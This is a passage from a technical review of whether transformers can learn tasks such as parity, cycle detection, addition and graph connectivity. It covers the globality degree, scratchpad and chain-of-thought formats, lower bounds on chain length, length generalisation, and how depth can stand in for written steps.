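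Each block of three edges then describes a random permutation of three objects. The first block connects $a_0$, $b_0$ and $c_0$ to $a_1$, $b_1$ and $c_1$, the second connects these to the next three vertices, and the last connects back to the marked vertices. Composing all $n$ permutations shows where each marked vertex leads after $n$ steps. If every marked vertex leads back to itself, there are three cycles; otherwise there is one.

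The theorem applies to regular transformers trained by gradient descent on the loss averaged over all possible inputs. Training may use a polynomial number of steps and a polynomial learning rate, with capped gradients and either added noise or limited-precision weights. Under these conditions, the transformer never does noticeably better than a model that always gives the same prediction.

The proof recovers the symmetry that the original cycle task lacks. The position vectors are random and attention is bidirectional, so the transformer's initial state is equally likely to suit any order of the blocks. Training on the true order is therefore as hard as training on a version where some neighbouring blocks have been secretly swapped. There are $2^{\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor}$ such versions, and they play the same role as the possible secret subsets in parity.

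These versions have nearly unrelated answers, because the order of permutations matters. Swapping two objects and then rotating all three gives a different result from rotating first and then swapping. Let $f$ be the correct answer, scored as $-2$ for three cycles and $1$ for one so that its average is zero, and let $f'$ be the answer after a random set of neighbouring blocks has changed places. Unless every exchanged pair consists only of permutations that rotate the objects or leave them alone, $f$ and $f'$ are independent. For a single pair the probability of this exception is 1/4, and over many pairs it becomes tiny. Abbe and colleagues obtain

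$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_X[f(X)\, f'(X)]\big)^2\Big] \le 8 \cdot 2^{-n/3},$$

where the outer average is over the choice of exchanged pairs.

The rest of the argument resembles the one for parity. No fixed function with values between $-1$ and $1$ can correlate with more than a few of the versions, and its average squared correlation is at most $3 \cdot 2^{-n/6}$. The gradient is therefore almost the same as it would be if the labels were random with the same overall frequencies. Over a polynomial number of updates, the small differences add up to at most a polynomial times $2^{-n/12}$, so the transformer ends up with essentially the same weights as if it had trained on random labels.

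The obstacle here is learning to compose the permutations. A circuit can compose them using only running parities and a sum modulo 3, both of which are in $TC^0$. A program that reads the blocks in order is even simpler, since it only has to store which of six arrangements it has reached.

The bound is asymptotic, like the parity theorems. Ignoring polynomial factors, the limit of $3 \cdot 2^{-n/6}$ falls below 1 only when $n \geq 10$ and below 0.01 only when $n \geq 50$. The theorem also covers only this variant, and nobody has proved the positive direction of the conjecture. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, describe the lower bounds from globality as largely conjectural outside special cases. They also point out that the proof needs bidirectional attention on the input, and extending it to causally masked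 transformers is an open problem.

### Does a larger model help?

Abbe and colleagues tested the original cycle task with three sizes of GPT-2-style transformer, all trained from scratch.

| Parameters | Layers | Heads | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 million | 6 | 6 | 384 |
| About 25 million | 8 | 8 | 512 |
| About 85 million | 12 | 12 | 768 |

Each training iteration used 512 fresh examples, with vertex names drawn from a list of 1,000. The number of iterations a model needed to reach 95% accuracy, the threshold for having learned the task, rose roughly exponentially with $n$. When $n$ was 7 (graphs with only 14 vertices) or higher, the smallest model failed to reach that threshold within 100,000 iterations, or 51.2 million examples.

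Increasing the number of parameters more than eightfold did not remove this growth, so moderate scaling does not make up for whatever the models lacked. The experiment shows little more about scale, because the largest model was small for a language model and a steep polynomial looks much like an exponential over such a short range of $n$. The smallest model might also have succeeded if training had continued past the 100,000-iteration limit. The stronger claim, that no polynomial increase in size would help, comes from the theorem, which concerns a different version of the task and assumes transformers with bidirectional attention and random position vectors. The models in the experiment used causal masking and learned position vectors.

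The choice of training examples made a larger difference. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on an equal mixture of cycle tasks with $n$ from 2 to 7. The model learned the sizes from smallest to largest, and began to do better than chance on graphs with $n = 7$ within the first 30,000 iterations. A model trained only on graphs with $n = 7$ had learned nothing after 100,000 iterations.

The rule was the same in both cases, but the mixture has low globality because a few edges are enough to determine the answer for its smallest graphs. This is good evidence that difficulty depends on the distribution of examples and not just on the rule. However, because the mixture's globality is constant, the conjecture predicts only that the model can beat guessing on the mixture as a whole, which it could do by learning only the small graphs. The model also learned the larger ones, which suggests that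 learning short paths helped it with longer ones. The globality degree doesn't measure this kind of help.

### The problem of full parity

Full parity is the most awkward case for the conjecture. Its globality is 0, and independent random bits satisfy the conditions on the inputs, so the conjecture predicts that a regular transformer can learn it. Abbe and colleagues accept this prediction. They argue that if a transformer mostly ignores its position vectors, the first layer will roughly average the input bits. This average has only $n+1$ possible values, and the later layers could memorise the right answer for each.

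Real transformers often don't manage this. In the earlier experiments, a four-layer model could not fit full parity even on 8-bit inputs, although some encoders learned it at 25 bits. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) constructs a four-layer transformer that computes full parity at every input length, with either bidirectional or causal attention, so limited expressivity doesn't explain these failures.

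Amiri and colleagues conclude that the conjecture is more optimistic here than their own sensitivity-based account, which predicts difficulty whether or not the answer follows from a count. Both predict that the cycle task is hard.

These failures don't strictly refute the conjecture. The model that failed at 8 bits used causal masking and rotary positions, neither of which the conjecture requires. The conjecture also requires only a slight advantage over guessing. Hahn and Rofin's theorem about sharp minima covers bidirectional encoders, but only those that compute parity accurately. A function that equals parity on 2% of inputs and is constant on the rest can agree with parity about 51% of the time with only about 2% of its sensitivity. This would count as weak learning, and little about it follows from the theorem.

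In practice, though, low globality alone doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn a task. Full parity has the lowest possible globality, but it is a standard example of a task that transformers fail to learn.

Whether a network learns may depend as much on its starting weights as on the task. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) studies how fully connected two-layer networks learn parities of all but a constant number of the input bits. When the starting weights are randomly chosen from $+1$ and $-1$, stochastic gradient descent learns these parities perfectly. When they are Gaussian, the paper proves that gradient descent with limited precision fails for one loss function.

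The globality degree is the same in both cases because it depends only on the data. For fully connected networks, Abbe and colleagues would leave the histogram out of the definition, which makes the globality of these parities nearly $n$ and predicts that the networks will fail to learn them. This prediction matches the Gaussian result but not the other result, so the conjecture's requirement of Gaussian starting weights matters.

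Another possible exception is the edge-lookup task that Altabaa and colleagues found hard to learn from final answers alone. The task has constant globality because four tokens, the two vertices in the question and the two in the first listed edge, give some information about whether the edge is in the list. With $m$ edges, the two pairs match in about one of every $2m$ examples, and the answer is then yes. This task is weaker evidence than full parity because the experiment required 90% accuracy, not just an advantage over guessing, and because larger graphs need more vertex names, which breaks the condition of a fixed set of tokens.

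This evidence supports the negative direction of the conjecture better than the positive one. Transformers without intermediate steps have fairly reliably struggled with high-globality tasks, but tasks with low globality can also be hard.

### Comparison with other measures

Leap complexity also measures how hard a single function is to learn, but it was designed for fully connected networks with independent inputs. It treats the function as a sum of products of bits, which the learner adds one at a time in the best possible order. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one product introduces. For example, $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 1 because each product introduces only one new bit, while $x_1x_2x_3$ alone has a leap of 3.

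| Measure | What it describes | Main setting | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical dimension | A class of functions | Learners that use only averages over the data | Cost of finding the right function in the class |
| Leap complexity | One function | Fully connected networks, independent inputs | Cost of learning the whole function |
| Globality degree | One distribution of inputs and answers | Transformers, any tokens | Whether the model can start to learn |

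The last column matters most in tasks that are partly easy. For example, the answer might be the second bit whenever the first bit is 1, and the parity of a large secret subset of the other bits whenever it is 0. A model that always outputs the second bit is right 75% of the time, so the globality is at most 1. But learning the rest of the task is as hard as learning the large parity, and the task's leap is large. Abbe and colleagues suggest a "globality leap" as a future extension that would also cover later stages of learning.

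### Work since the conjecture

Later research has tested and adapted the idea without settling it. Altabaa and colleagues still describe the link between constant globality and weak learning as a conjecture. There has been more progress on full parity, with *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* crediting Shoshani and Shamir, along with a group that includes Abbe, with the first proofs that this single fixed function is hard to learn by gradient descent. These results directly address a single function, as the globality degree was meant to do, but they also make it less likely that a low globality degree is a good guide to whether full parity can be learned.

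*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) uses a more specific measure of locality for sums, a bound on how far a carry can influence later digits. This bound is easier to interpret for arithmetic than a count of informative tokens.

*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) offers the most direct criticism, concluding that globality alone does not determine how hard a rule is to learn. Its experiments use diffusion transformers, which generate samples by gradually removing noise. The models learned to produce samples with exactly $K$ positive bits about as quickly as samples that obey parities of two or three bits, and the value of $K$ made little difference. The rule fixing the number of positive bits involves every bit, so by an informal notion of globality it should have been much harder to learn.

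But the token histogram records the number of positive bits, so Abbe and colleagues' definition already treats this rule as easy. The result is better evidence that counting is easy for transformers than that the conjecture is wrong, and it comes from models that generate whole samples instead of answering a question about one. Full parity remains puzzling, though, because the histogram gives the count there too, and the only further step is to decide whether it is odd.

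## Which intermediate steps overcome the globality barrier?

The globality barrier applies to a model that has to answer immediately. With a scratchpad, a model only has to get from the input and the steps so far to the next step, so Abbe and colleagues apply the same measure to each step separately. Let $X$ be an input of $n$ tokens and $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ the steps, ending with the answer. The autoregressive globality is the smallest $k$ for which every step $t$ has a set $S_t$ of at most $k$ positions, among the input and the earlier steps, with

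$$I\big((X, Y_{<t})[S_t],\, \hat{P}_{X, Y_{<t}};\, Y_t\big) \ge n^{-c}.$$

$Y_{<t}$ stands for the steps before $t$, and the token histogram $\hat{P}$ now counts those steps too. The hardest step determines the scratchpad's globality, so a single step that depends on half of the input makes it high, even if the other hundred steps are easy.

Researchers can use autoregressive globality to check a proposed scratchpad before training anything. If it stays constant as the input grows, a transformer should be able to start learning every step efficiently. But errors add up along a chain, so each step has to be accurate, not just slightly better than a guess. Abbe and colleagues note that the measure is mostly relevant when doing slightly better than guessing on a step leads to learning it fully.

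### Running parities and a walk around a cycle

In a scratchpad of running parities, each step depends on at most two tokens, the previous parity and one input bit, so Abbe and colleagues give this scratchpad a globality of 2 for any input length. Strictly, 2 is an upper limit, because the token counts can provide a little more information. A tree of two-bit parities also has a globality of at most 2, because each step combines two earlier tokens.

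A 10-million-parameter transformer that used running parities as intermediate steps learned the parity of the first 200 of 400 bits in few iterations with every random seed. Without these steps, the task's globality is about 200.

Amiri and colleagues tested steps that were further apart. They trained two-layer transformers on the full parity of up to 500 bits and wrote down only every $j$-th running parity, so each step depended on $j+1$ tokens. Training succeeded across input lengths when $j$ was no more than about 3. Globalities of 2 and 11 both count as constant under the definition, but finding the right tokens becomes much harder between them. Among 100 tokens there are 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four.

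For the cycle task, Abbe and colleagues use a depth-first search. Every vertex has one outgoing edge, so the search just follows the edges from one queried vertex until it reaches the other or returns to its start. The table has an example of each outcome.

| | Two cycles | One cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | a→x, n→y, q→a, t→n, y→t, x→q | a→x, n→y, q→t, t→n, y→a, x→q |
| Queried vertices | a and t | a and t |
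| Walk | a, x, q, a | a, x, q, t |
| Answer | 0 (not connected) | 1 (connected) |

The globality of this scratchpad is 3. The three tokens are the current vertex and the two ends of the first edge in the list. In one of every $2n$ examples, that edge starts at the current vertex, so its other end is the next step. This is enough information to meet the threshold, whereas without the walk, a learner needs more than $n$ edges to meet it.

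In the parity scratchpad, two fixed positions completely determine the next running parity, but in the walk scratchpad, three fixed positions reveal the next vertex only occasionally. To predict the walk accurately, a model has to find a different edge in each example by matching names. Attention is well suited to this lookup, which probably explains how the model gets from a slight initial advantage to a full solution. In experiments, a transformer trained on these walks learned the cycle task easily as $n$ increased.

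### Extra tokens without correct steps

Abbe and colleagues call a scratchpad "educated" if the model is trained on the correct steps, as in both examples above. In an "agnostic" scratchpad, the model can write anything, and training scores only the final answer. The agnostic case matters because researchers often don't know which steps to teach. If they can already compute the steps easily, they could also just give them to the model.

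Conjecture 2 in the paper describes how such training might work. The model writes a scratchpad for a random example. For each position, the training program tries every other possible token, lets the model rewrite the rest from there, and assigns that token the loss on the resulting final answer. It then updates the weights so that tokens leading to better answers become more likely. This is close to reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The conjecture is that a regular transformer trained this way can efficiently begin to learn a task if and only if the task itself has constant globality. The extra tokens would then provide memory and computation but would not overcome the barrier.

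Theorem 2 proves the negative half for the variant with one cycle or three. The scratchpad may have any polynomial length, and the loss is an average over all the scratchpads the model might write. The proof is nearly the same as without a scratchpad. The correct answer affects training only through the final loss, and the average loss the model would receive for each possible answer is still a function of the input, however it uses its scratchpad. The earlier argument about reordered versions of the task therefore still applies.

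The theorem has the same restrictions as before. For example, it doesn't cover pretrained language models, which may already write some useful steps before training on the new task.

Filler tokens are even more restrictive, because the model can't choose what to write. Amiri and colleagues study them in a simplified transformer with hard attention, where each head reads only the position with the highest score instead of averaging over many. In this model, the number of filler tokens needed for full parity grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

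Amiri and colleagues show that an exponential number of filler tokens is enough. Their construction assigns one filler position to each possible input string. Each position checks whether the input matches its string, and a final position finds the match and looks up the answer. This takes 258 tokens for 8 bits and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 64 bits, where running parities need only 64. Unlike Theorem 2, this result concerns what the model can compute, not what it can learn. They also trained ordinary transformers with filler tokens, which helped much less than real steps, even when they far outnumbered the input bits.

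### Why correct steps may not extend to longer problems

An educated scratchpad makes the cycle task learnable, but Abbe and colleagues found that the model may learn it only for walks of the length it saw in training. All their graphs had 24 vertices. Every training walk had 6 steps, because connected vertices were 6 steps apart on a single cycle, and unconnected ones were on separate cycles of 6 and 18 vertices, with the walk always starting on the smaller cycle. The test used ordinary cycle tasks with walks of 12 steps.

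The model soon reached perfect accuracy on the training distribution but failed on the longer walks. The inputs had the same number of edges in both cases, so unfamiliar input positions can't explain the failure. Abbe and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the number of steps. The failure may also be partly due to how the model represented positions. It had a separate learned vector for each one, and the second half of a 12-step walk lies in positions that never occurred during training.

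Their solution is the inductive scratchpad, a kind of educated scratchpad in which each state depends only on the question $Q$ and the previous state:

$$s[1] = g(Q, \emptyset), \qquad s[i] = g(Q, s[i-1]).$$

The model has to learn one function, $g$, which it can then apply any number of times. In the two-cycle example, the states are "a", "x", "q" and "a; 0". The last state contains both the vertex and the answer because the model can infer from the question that returning to "a" ends the walk.

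Special tokens mark the end of the question and separate the states, but the model would probably not learn from those markers alone to ignore the older states. Abbe and colleagues enforce this by changing which tokens can attend to which others. They also renumber the positions. For three states, a training sequence looks like this:

| | Question | State 1 | State 1 (copy) | State 2 | State 2 (copy) | State 3 |
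|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Counts toward the loss | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Position numbers | From 0 | From $t$ | From $t$ | Continue | From $t$ | Continue |

Here $t$ is the number of tokens in the question. Each token can attend to earlier tokens in its own group and to the question. When the model learns state 3, it can therefore attend to the question and state 2 but not to state 1. Position numbers restart in every group, so the previous state always appears immediately after the question, whether the model is learning the second step or the hundredth. Copying the states ensures that each one counts toward the loss only once.

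At test time, a program can delete all but the latest state before the model writes the next one, which also keeps the context short. Language models normally store intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, but the model has to recompute those for the latest state because it first computed them while that state could attend to the previous one.

Relative position encodings, which represent the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, don't offer the same benefit, because the distance from the current state to the question still grows with every step. Even if each layer can look back only a short way, several layers together can pass on information from much older states.

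### How far the inductive version extends

With the inductive scratchpad, the model trained on walks of 6 steps succeeded on walks of 12. Abbe and colleagues then applied the method to parity and addition. The figures in the table are medians over ten random seeds, with the best seeds' results in brackets where they differed.

| Task | Input format | Trained on | Extends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle task | List of edges | 6 steps | 12 steps |
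| Full parity | Bits scattered among 60 places | Up to 30 bits | 50 bits (55) |
| Addition | Digits scattered among blanks | Up to 10 digits | 18 digits (20) |
| Addition | Numbers padded with random text | Up to 4 digits | 26 digits (30) |

For parity, they place the bits at random among a fixed number of positions and leave the others blank. With 12 positions, an input might be `_01_10_0__1_`. Each state contains the position of the next bit, its value and the running parity. Counting positions from zero, the second state is position 2, value 1, parity 1, and the third is position 4, value 1, parity 0. Because of the blanks, even training inputs with few bits span all 60 positions, so the model learns to read every position. The result shows that the model can handle more bits and more steps, but not that it can read a longer input.

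The first addition format works in much the same way. Its states record the positions of the two current digits, the carry and the answer so far.

The second format goes further by making every step nearly identical. Random text pads both numbers to a fixed width, with a marker where the digits begin. After each step, both padded numbers rotate one place to the right, so the next two digits to add are always in the last place. To add 46 and 98, the model first adds 6 and 8, writes 4 and carries 1. It then rotates both numbers, adds 4, 9 and the carry, and writes another 4. When both markers reach the last place, it adds the remaining carry and finishes with 144. Each state contains everything the model needs for the next one, so the model no longer sees even the original question.

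The jump from 4 digits to 26 therefore depends heavily on how the researchers formatted the input, and they acknowledge that this format is less natural than the one that extends from 10 digits to 18. The results also varied with the random seed and with settings such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Attention masking isn't the only way to extend parity to longer inputs, since an earlier method went from 30 bits to 50 by putting an index label before each bit.

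The walk experiment is better evidence for the inductive idea itself, because both versions had the same graphs and information. It still doesn't separate the effect of forgetting old states from the effect of renumbering positions.

### How many steps are necessary

A scratchpad can be long and still have low globality, and for some tasks a short one may be impossible. Amiri and colleagues prove lower bounds on chain length for hard-attention transformers with a fixed number of layers and heads. Their general result (Theorem 3.3) is that if the chain grows more slowly than the input, it is possible to fix a small fraction of the input tokens so that the answer no longer depends on the rest.

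The proof fixes input tokens until the remaining ones can't change the chain, working through the chain one token at a time. It first fixes a small share of the input so that everything the transformer computes from the input at any one position depends on at most $c$ of the remaining tokens, where $c$ doesn't grow with the input. For each head used to produce the first token of the chain, one of the positions it could attend to has the highest attainable score. Fixing at most $c$ more input tokens gives that position this score, and the head then attends there whatever the other inputs are. Doing this for all $H$ heads in each of the $L$ layers fixes the first token of the chain, and repeating it for a chain of $T$ tokens requires fixing at most $cHLT$ input tokens. If $T$ is small compared with the input length $N$, most of the input is still free but can no longer affect the answer.

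Full parity can't be determined in this way, because a single free bit is always enough to change it. A chain for parity must therefore have a length proportional to $N$ (Theorem 4.2), so running parities are as short as possible up to a constant factor. The chain could include only every third running parity, but not only $\sqrt{N}$ of them. By contrast, a single 0 is enough to show that not all the bits are 1, so a hard-attention head can check whether they are by looking for a 0, without any chain. Every task that a finite-state machine can solve either needs no chain or needs one whose length grows in proportion to the input.

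The same theorem applies to the cycle task, so a walk of length $n$ can't be shortened by more than a constant factor either. For reachability in directed graphs without cycles, Amiri and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $|E| \log |V|$ on the length of the chain, where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $|V|$ the number of vertices. Their proof turns parity into a graph in which each bit has an "even" vertex and an "odd" vertex. If the bit is 0, edges lead from even to even and from odd to odd in the next pair, and if it is 1, they cross over. A path from the first even vertex to the last one exists only if the number of ones is even. The factor $\log |V|$ arises because the input spells out each vertex name in binary. A breadth-first search, which explores all the vertices one step away before going further, needs a chain whose length is of the same order.

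These bounds don't apply directly to ordinary transformers, some of which can compute parity without a chain. Amiri and colleagues argue that the high sensitivity of these tasks makes such solutions hard to learn, so in practice a chain is still necessary. They leave open whether ordinary transformers could learn substantially shorter chains.

### Levels of a tree and tokens in a chain

The parity tree of Kim and Suzuki is consistent with a linear lower bound because the bound counts tokens rather than levels. The tree for $k$ bits has only $\log_2 k$ levels, but it has $k-1$ intermediate values. For 32 bits, the 5 levels have 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 values, or 31 in total. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) uses the same decomposition, with a height of $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ and a training loss summed over $k-1$ tokens.

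The number of levels matters when a model can calculate several values at once. Kim and Suzuki's transformer updates all its step positions in each pass. With the usual causal mask, a later step can depend on any earlier one, so the chain may take up to $k-1$ passes to settle. If each step can use only values from lower levels, $\log_2 k$ passes are enough. A language model that writes one token at a time needs $k-1$ passes for either arrangement. A tree can therefore reduce the number of passes, and the distance over which errors accumulate, without reducing how much the model must write.

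### When earlier correct tokens don't help

Correct intermediate tokens do not always help, as multiplication shows. When a model writes a product digit by digit, it has the earlier digits available when predicting the later ones, just as it does with running parities. Baliga and Kim (2026) prove in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* that the earlier digits barely help in the middle of the product. In their model, each head can read only the $k$ highest-scoring positions. Given two random 1,000-bit numbers and the first 999 bits of their product, a one-layer transformer whose heads read 8 positions in total predicts the next bit with an advantage of less than $3.01 \times 10^{-15}$ over guessing.

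The earlier bits contain useful information. An unrestricted program could predict the next bit with probability at least 7/8 from the earlier bits, one of the two numbers, and only the last three bits of the other. But extracting this information takes something like long division, which a few attention heads can't carry out in one pass.

The bounds of Amiri and colleagues concern the worst input of each length, but Baliga and Kim prove a linear lower bound for randomly chosen numbers. If the scratchpad is shorter than a certain small fraction of $N$, the probability of writing the whole product correctly is exponentially small, even if the vocabulary grows. For one layer with one head that reads a single position, the result holds for scratchpads of up to $N/4096$ tokens, and only for numbers longer than 8,192 bits. Baliga and Kim also construct a one-layer transformer that needs only a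 linear number of steps, improving on the $N \log N$ of Amiri and colleagues.

Well-chosen steps work at ordinary lengths. When Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on the steps of a Fourier-based method, the models multiplied binary numbers of 8 to 16 digits with at least 99.8% accuracy.

### A limit on chains that extend to any length

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a polynomial number of steps greatly extends what a transformer can compute, but they did not prove that a model trained on short chains will continue correctly on longer ones. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, find that requiring this generalization removes most of the added power. With a fixed set of tokens and standard position encodings, transformers whose chains reliably extend to longer problems can solve only problems in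 $TC^0$, the same class that limits transformers answering without steps.

Their argument uses C-RASP, a simple programming language that counts tokens and compares the counts. Earlier work had proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP can express, and experimental results with real transformers have mostly matched this. Kraus and colleagues extend the language to programs that write a chain, and prove that every yes/no question such a program can answer is in $TC^0$ (Theorem 3.4). For problems outside $TC^0$, however long the training examples become, the same idealised learner will still fail at some longer test length. The theorem doesn't rule out generalising from 30 steps to 60, and real training may not behave like the idealised learner.

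A model that simulates a computer has difficulty with two operations. It has to copy arbitrary strings, and it loses its place in the string when a pattern repeats. It also has to find the latest value of a memory cell among many older ones, which becomes harder as the chain grows.

Signpost tokens solve the copying problem. Each position in the input has its own unique token, which the model repeats whenever it refers to that position, so the vocabulary has to grow with the input. To avoid searching for a cell's latest value, the chain records changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the chain contains the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1 for its signpost. The model can count two changes to 1 and one away from it, and conclude that the cell now contains 1 without knowing which change came last. With both techniques, a chain can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical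 model of a computer. For a fixed machine, the chain's length is proportional to the running time plus the input length (Theorem 3.8).

Parity is in $TC^0$, so it needs no signposts, but the format of its steps still matters. Kraus and colleagues use a chain that alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has one more token than there are ones in the input. For the input 1101, the chain is "even, odd, even, odd", and its last token is the answer. Each step depends only on the previous token and on token counts, and the globality degree already includes those counts.

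Transformers with 25 million parameters were trained on problems of length up to 30 and tested on lengths up to 60. The alternating format worked at twice the training length, while a naive chain for parity failed. On a task that tracks five objects through repeated rearrangements, which is probably outside $TC^0$, signposts extended accurate performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved it further. These results come from the best three seeds, selected on data that included longer problems, so a typical run may do worse. Constant globality at each step is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a model can learn a chain at its training length, but it doesn't predict whether the model will work on longer problems.

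The inductive scratchpads of Abbe and colleagues are compatible with the theorem because parity and addition are in $TC^0$, and because the theorem describes the standard set-up, which does not mask old states. Their formats also have features that resemble signposts. The states for parity refer to numbered positions, and every vertex in the cycle task has a unique name, which makes the next edge easy to find.

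A real transformer has a limited context, so it needs only a limited number of signposts. Kraus and colleagues estimate that half as many signposts as the context has tokens would be enough. During training, they start the signposts at a random point in the vocabulary so that the model also learns the ones it will need for longer inputs. The change format is harder to apply to everyday reasoning, where it is often unclear what the memory cells would be.

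## Do transformers learn graph connectivity without writing out a path?

Extra layers can partly replace a written path. Each layer can multiply the length of the paths the model detects, whereas each written vertex extends a path by one edge. Small transformers learn connectivity this way, but only when the training graphs suit the model's depth.

### How depth replaces steps

The adjacency matrix $A$ of a graph has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins vertices $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. If the diagonal also contains 1s, so that every vertex counts as joined to itself, the entry of $A^k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is positive exactly when vertices $i$ and $j$ are at most $k$ edges apart. Cubing $A$ twice gives $A^9$, so its positive entries give every pair of vertices at most nine edges apart.

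Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, show that a layer of attention can do this cubing. Their simplified model has one token per vertex, and together the tokens form the matrix $h_0 = [I, A]$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each layer computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h\,W h^\top\big)\,h$$

and appends the result to $h$. The output is the sum of all the $n \times n$ blocks in $h$, and a positive entry means "connected". Suppose that $W$ is the identity. Then if $h$ contains $A^m$, the new part contains $A^m A^m A^m = A^{3m}$. In terms of the graph, a vertex attends to every vertex whose known surroundings overlap with its own, and copies those surroundings.

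In a chain of ten vertices, numbered 1 to 10, two layers are enough to connect the ends. At the start, vertex 1 has information about vertices 1 and 2, and vertex 3 has information about vertices 2, 3 and 4. These sets overlap at 2, so in the first layer vertex 1 attends to vertex 3 and copies its information about vertex 4. After this layer, each vertex has information about vertices up to three edges away. Vertex 1 covers vertices 1 to 4 and vertex 7 covers 4 to 10. These sets overlap at 4, so in the second layer vertex 1 attends to vertex 7 and copies its information about vertex 10, but it could not reach an eleventh vertex without another layer.

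In general, $L$ layers handle every graph whose diameter, the largest distance between any two connected vertices, is at most $3^L$ (Theorem 4.3). Five layers are therefore enough for distances of up to 243 edges.

Ye and colleagues also prove that no other choice of non-negative weights does better (Theorem 4.5). For two layers, the proof uses graphs of 23 vertices and considers two cases:

- On some graph, a layer links two vertices that are not connected. Later layers can't undo this error, because no weight is negative. At most 12 vertices are needed to cause it, so the other 11 can form a chain with a diameter of 10, and the model still makes the error on this new graph.
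- The model never makes such an error. Then it can only combine information that overlaps, so its range at most triples with each layer. After two layers it covers nine edges and misses the connection between the ends of the 11-vertex chain.

Ordinary training allows negative weights, but the trained models had the same limit. Two-layer models were over 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable on pairs further apart than that. A standard two-layer transformer also reached its limit at 9 edges.

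### Why a capable model learns a shortcut

Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on a billion random graphs with 20 vertices, in which each pair of vertices had an edge with probability 0.08. The model almost always classified every pair correctly as connected or not on new graphs of the same kind, but almost never on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, even though the longest path in these has nine edges, which is within the range of two layers. It also failed on graphs made of two separate cliques, groups in which every vertex is joined to every other. More layers and an extensive search over training settings did not help.

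The explanation begins with a symmetry. Renaming the vertices doesn't change which ones are connected, and the trained models came close to treating all vertices alike. In the simplified model, the weights of each layer then have the form

$$W_\ell = P_\ell \otimes I_n + Q_\ell \otimes J_n,$$

where $J_n$ is a matrix of ones, and $\otimes$ means that every entry of $P_\ell$ or $Q_\ell$ multiplies its own copy of the matrix on the right.

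The part with $I_n$ is the algorithmic channel, which combines overlapping surroundings as in the chain example. The part with $J_n$ ignores where the edges lead. In the first layer, it can score a pair of vertices by multiplying their degrees (numbers of neighbours). This shortcut is useful on random graphs, where two vertices with many neighbours usually belong to the same large component. It fails on two separate cliques of ten vertices, because every vertex has ten neighbours, counting itself, and every pair therefore scores 100 whether or not the two vertices are in the same clique.

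Pairs that are too far apart for the algorithmic channel can strengthen the shortcut. If a small change to $Q_\ell$ raises the score of pair $(i,j)$ by $D_{ij}$, its effect on the loss is proportional to the average of

$$\sum_{\text{unconnected}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected}} \frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\, D_{ij},$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability the model currently gives to the pair being connected. Training weakens the shortcut when this average is positive and strengthens it when it is negative. A connected pair with $\phi_{ij} = 0.99$ has a weight of only about 0.01, but one with $\phi_{ij} = 0.01$ has a weight of 99.

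Early in training, most connected pairs have a low $\phi_{ij}$, so both channels grow. The algorithmic channel then learns the pairs within its range, and their weights fall to nearly zero. If all connected pairs are within range, the errors on unconnected pairs dominate and the shortcut fades. The algorithmic channel cannot capture a connected pair more than $3^L$ edges apart, so that pair keeps a large weight and can offset many unconnected pairs.

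The theorem for graphs beyond the model's range (Theorem C.9) covers only connected graphs. Few of the random 20-vertex graphs are connected, since on average about four of their vertices have no edges. The formula suggests that a long component in a disconnected graph can have the same effect, but the outcome then depends on the balance between the two sums. The theory also assumes non-negative weights and exact symmetry, so it is a plausible but unproven account of what happened in the standard transformer.

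### What restricting the training graphs achieves

If distant pairs cause the shortcut, removing them from the training data should help. Ye and colleagues trained the same two-layer transformer only on random graphs with a diameter of at most 9, and it generalised to the two chains and did better on the two cliques. In a one-layer version of the simplified model, the same restriction raised the algorithmic channel's share of the squared weights to nearly 100%.

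A few training graphs beyond the limit did no harm to the simplified model, which still solved the chains perfectly as long as the algorithmic channel's share stayed above roughly 90%. One-layer models, which can cover three edges, did best when their training graphs had diameters of at most 3. They failed on longer chains when the maximum was 2 and relied more on degrees when it was 4.

The training data for these models contained no written paths, but it gave the correct answer for all 190 pairs of vertices in each graph. Some pairs are neighbours, so a single entry of the input is enough to answer them, and others are two or three edges apart. The easy pairs probably helped the models learn the harder ones, much as written steps would.

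This may partly explain why Altabaa and colleagues' transformers, which had only one answer per graph, failed on reachability. But they also had far fewer graphs, a causal mask and a different input format.

### How difficulty changes with graph and model size

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directed graphs with no cycles. Given a list of edges, a start and a goal, the model had to name the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. The researchers measured an example's difficulty by its lookahead, which is roughly how many edges the model must follow before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

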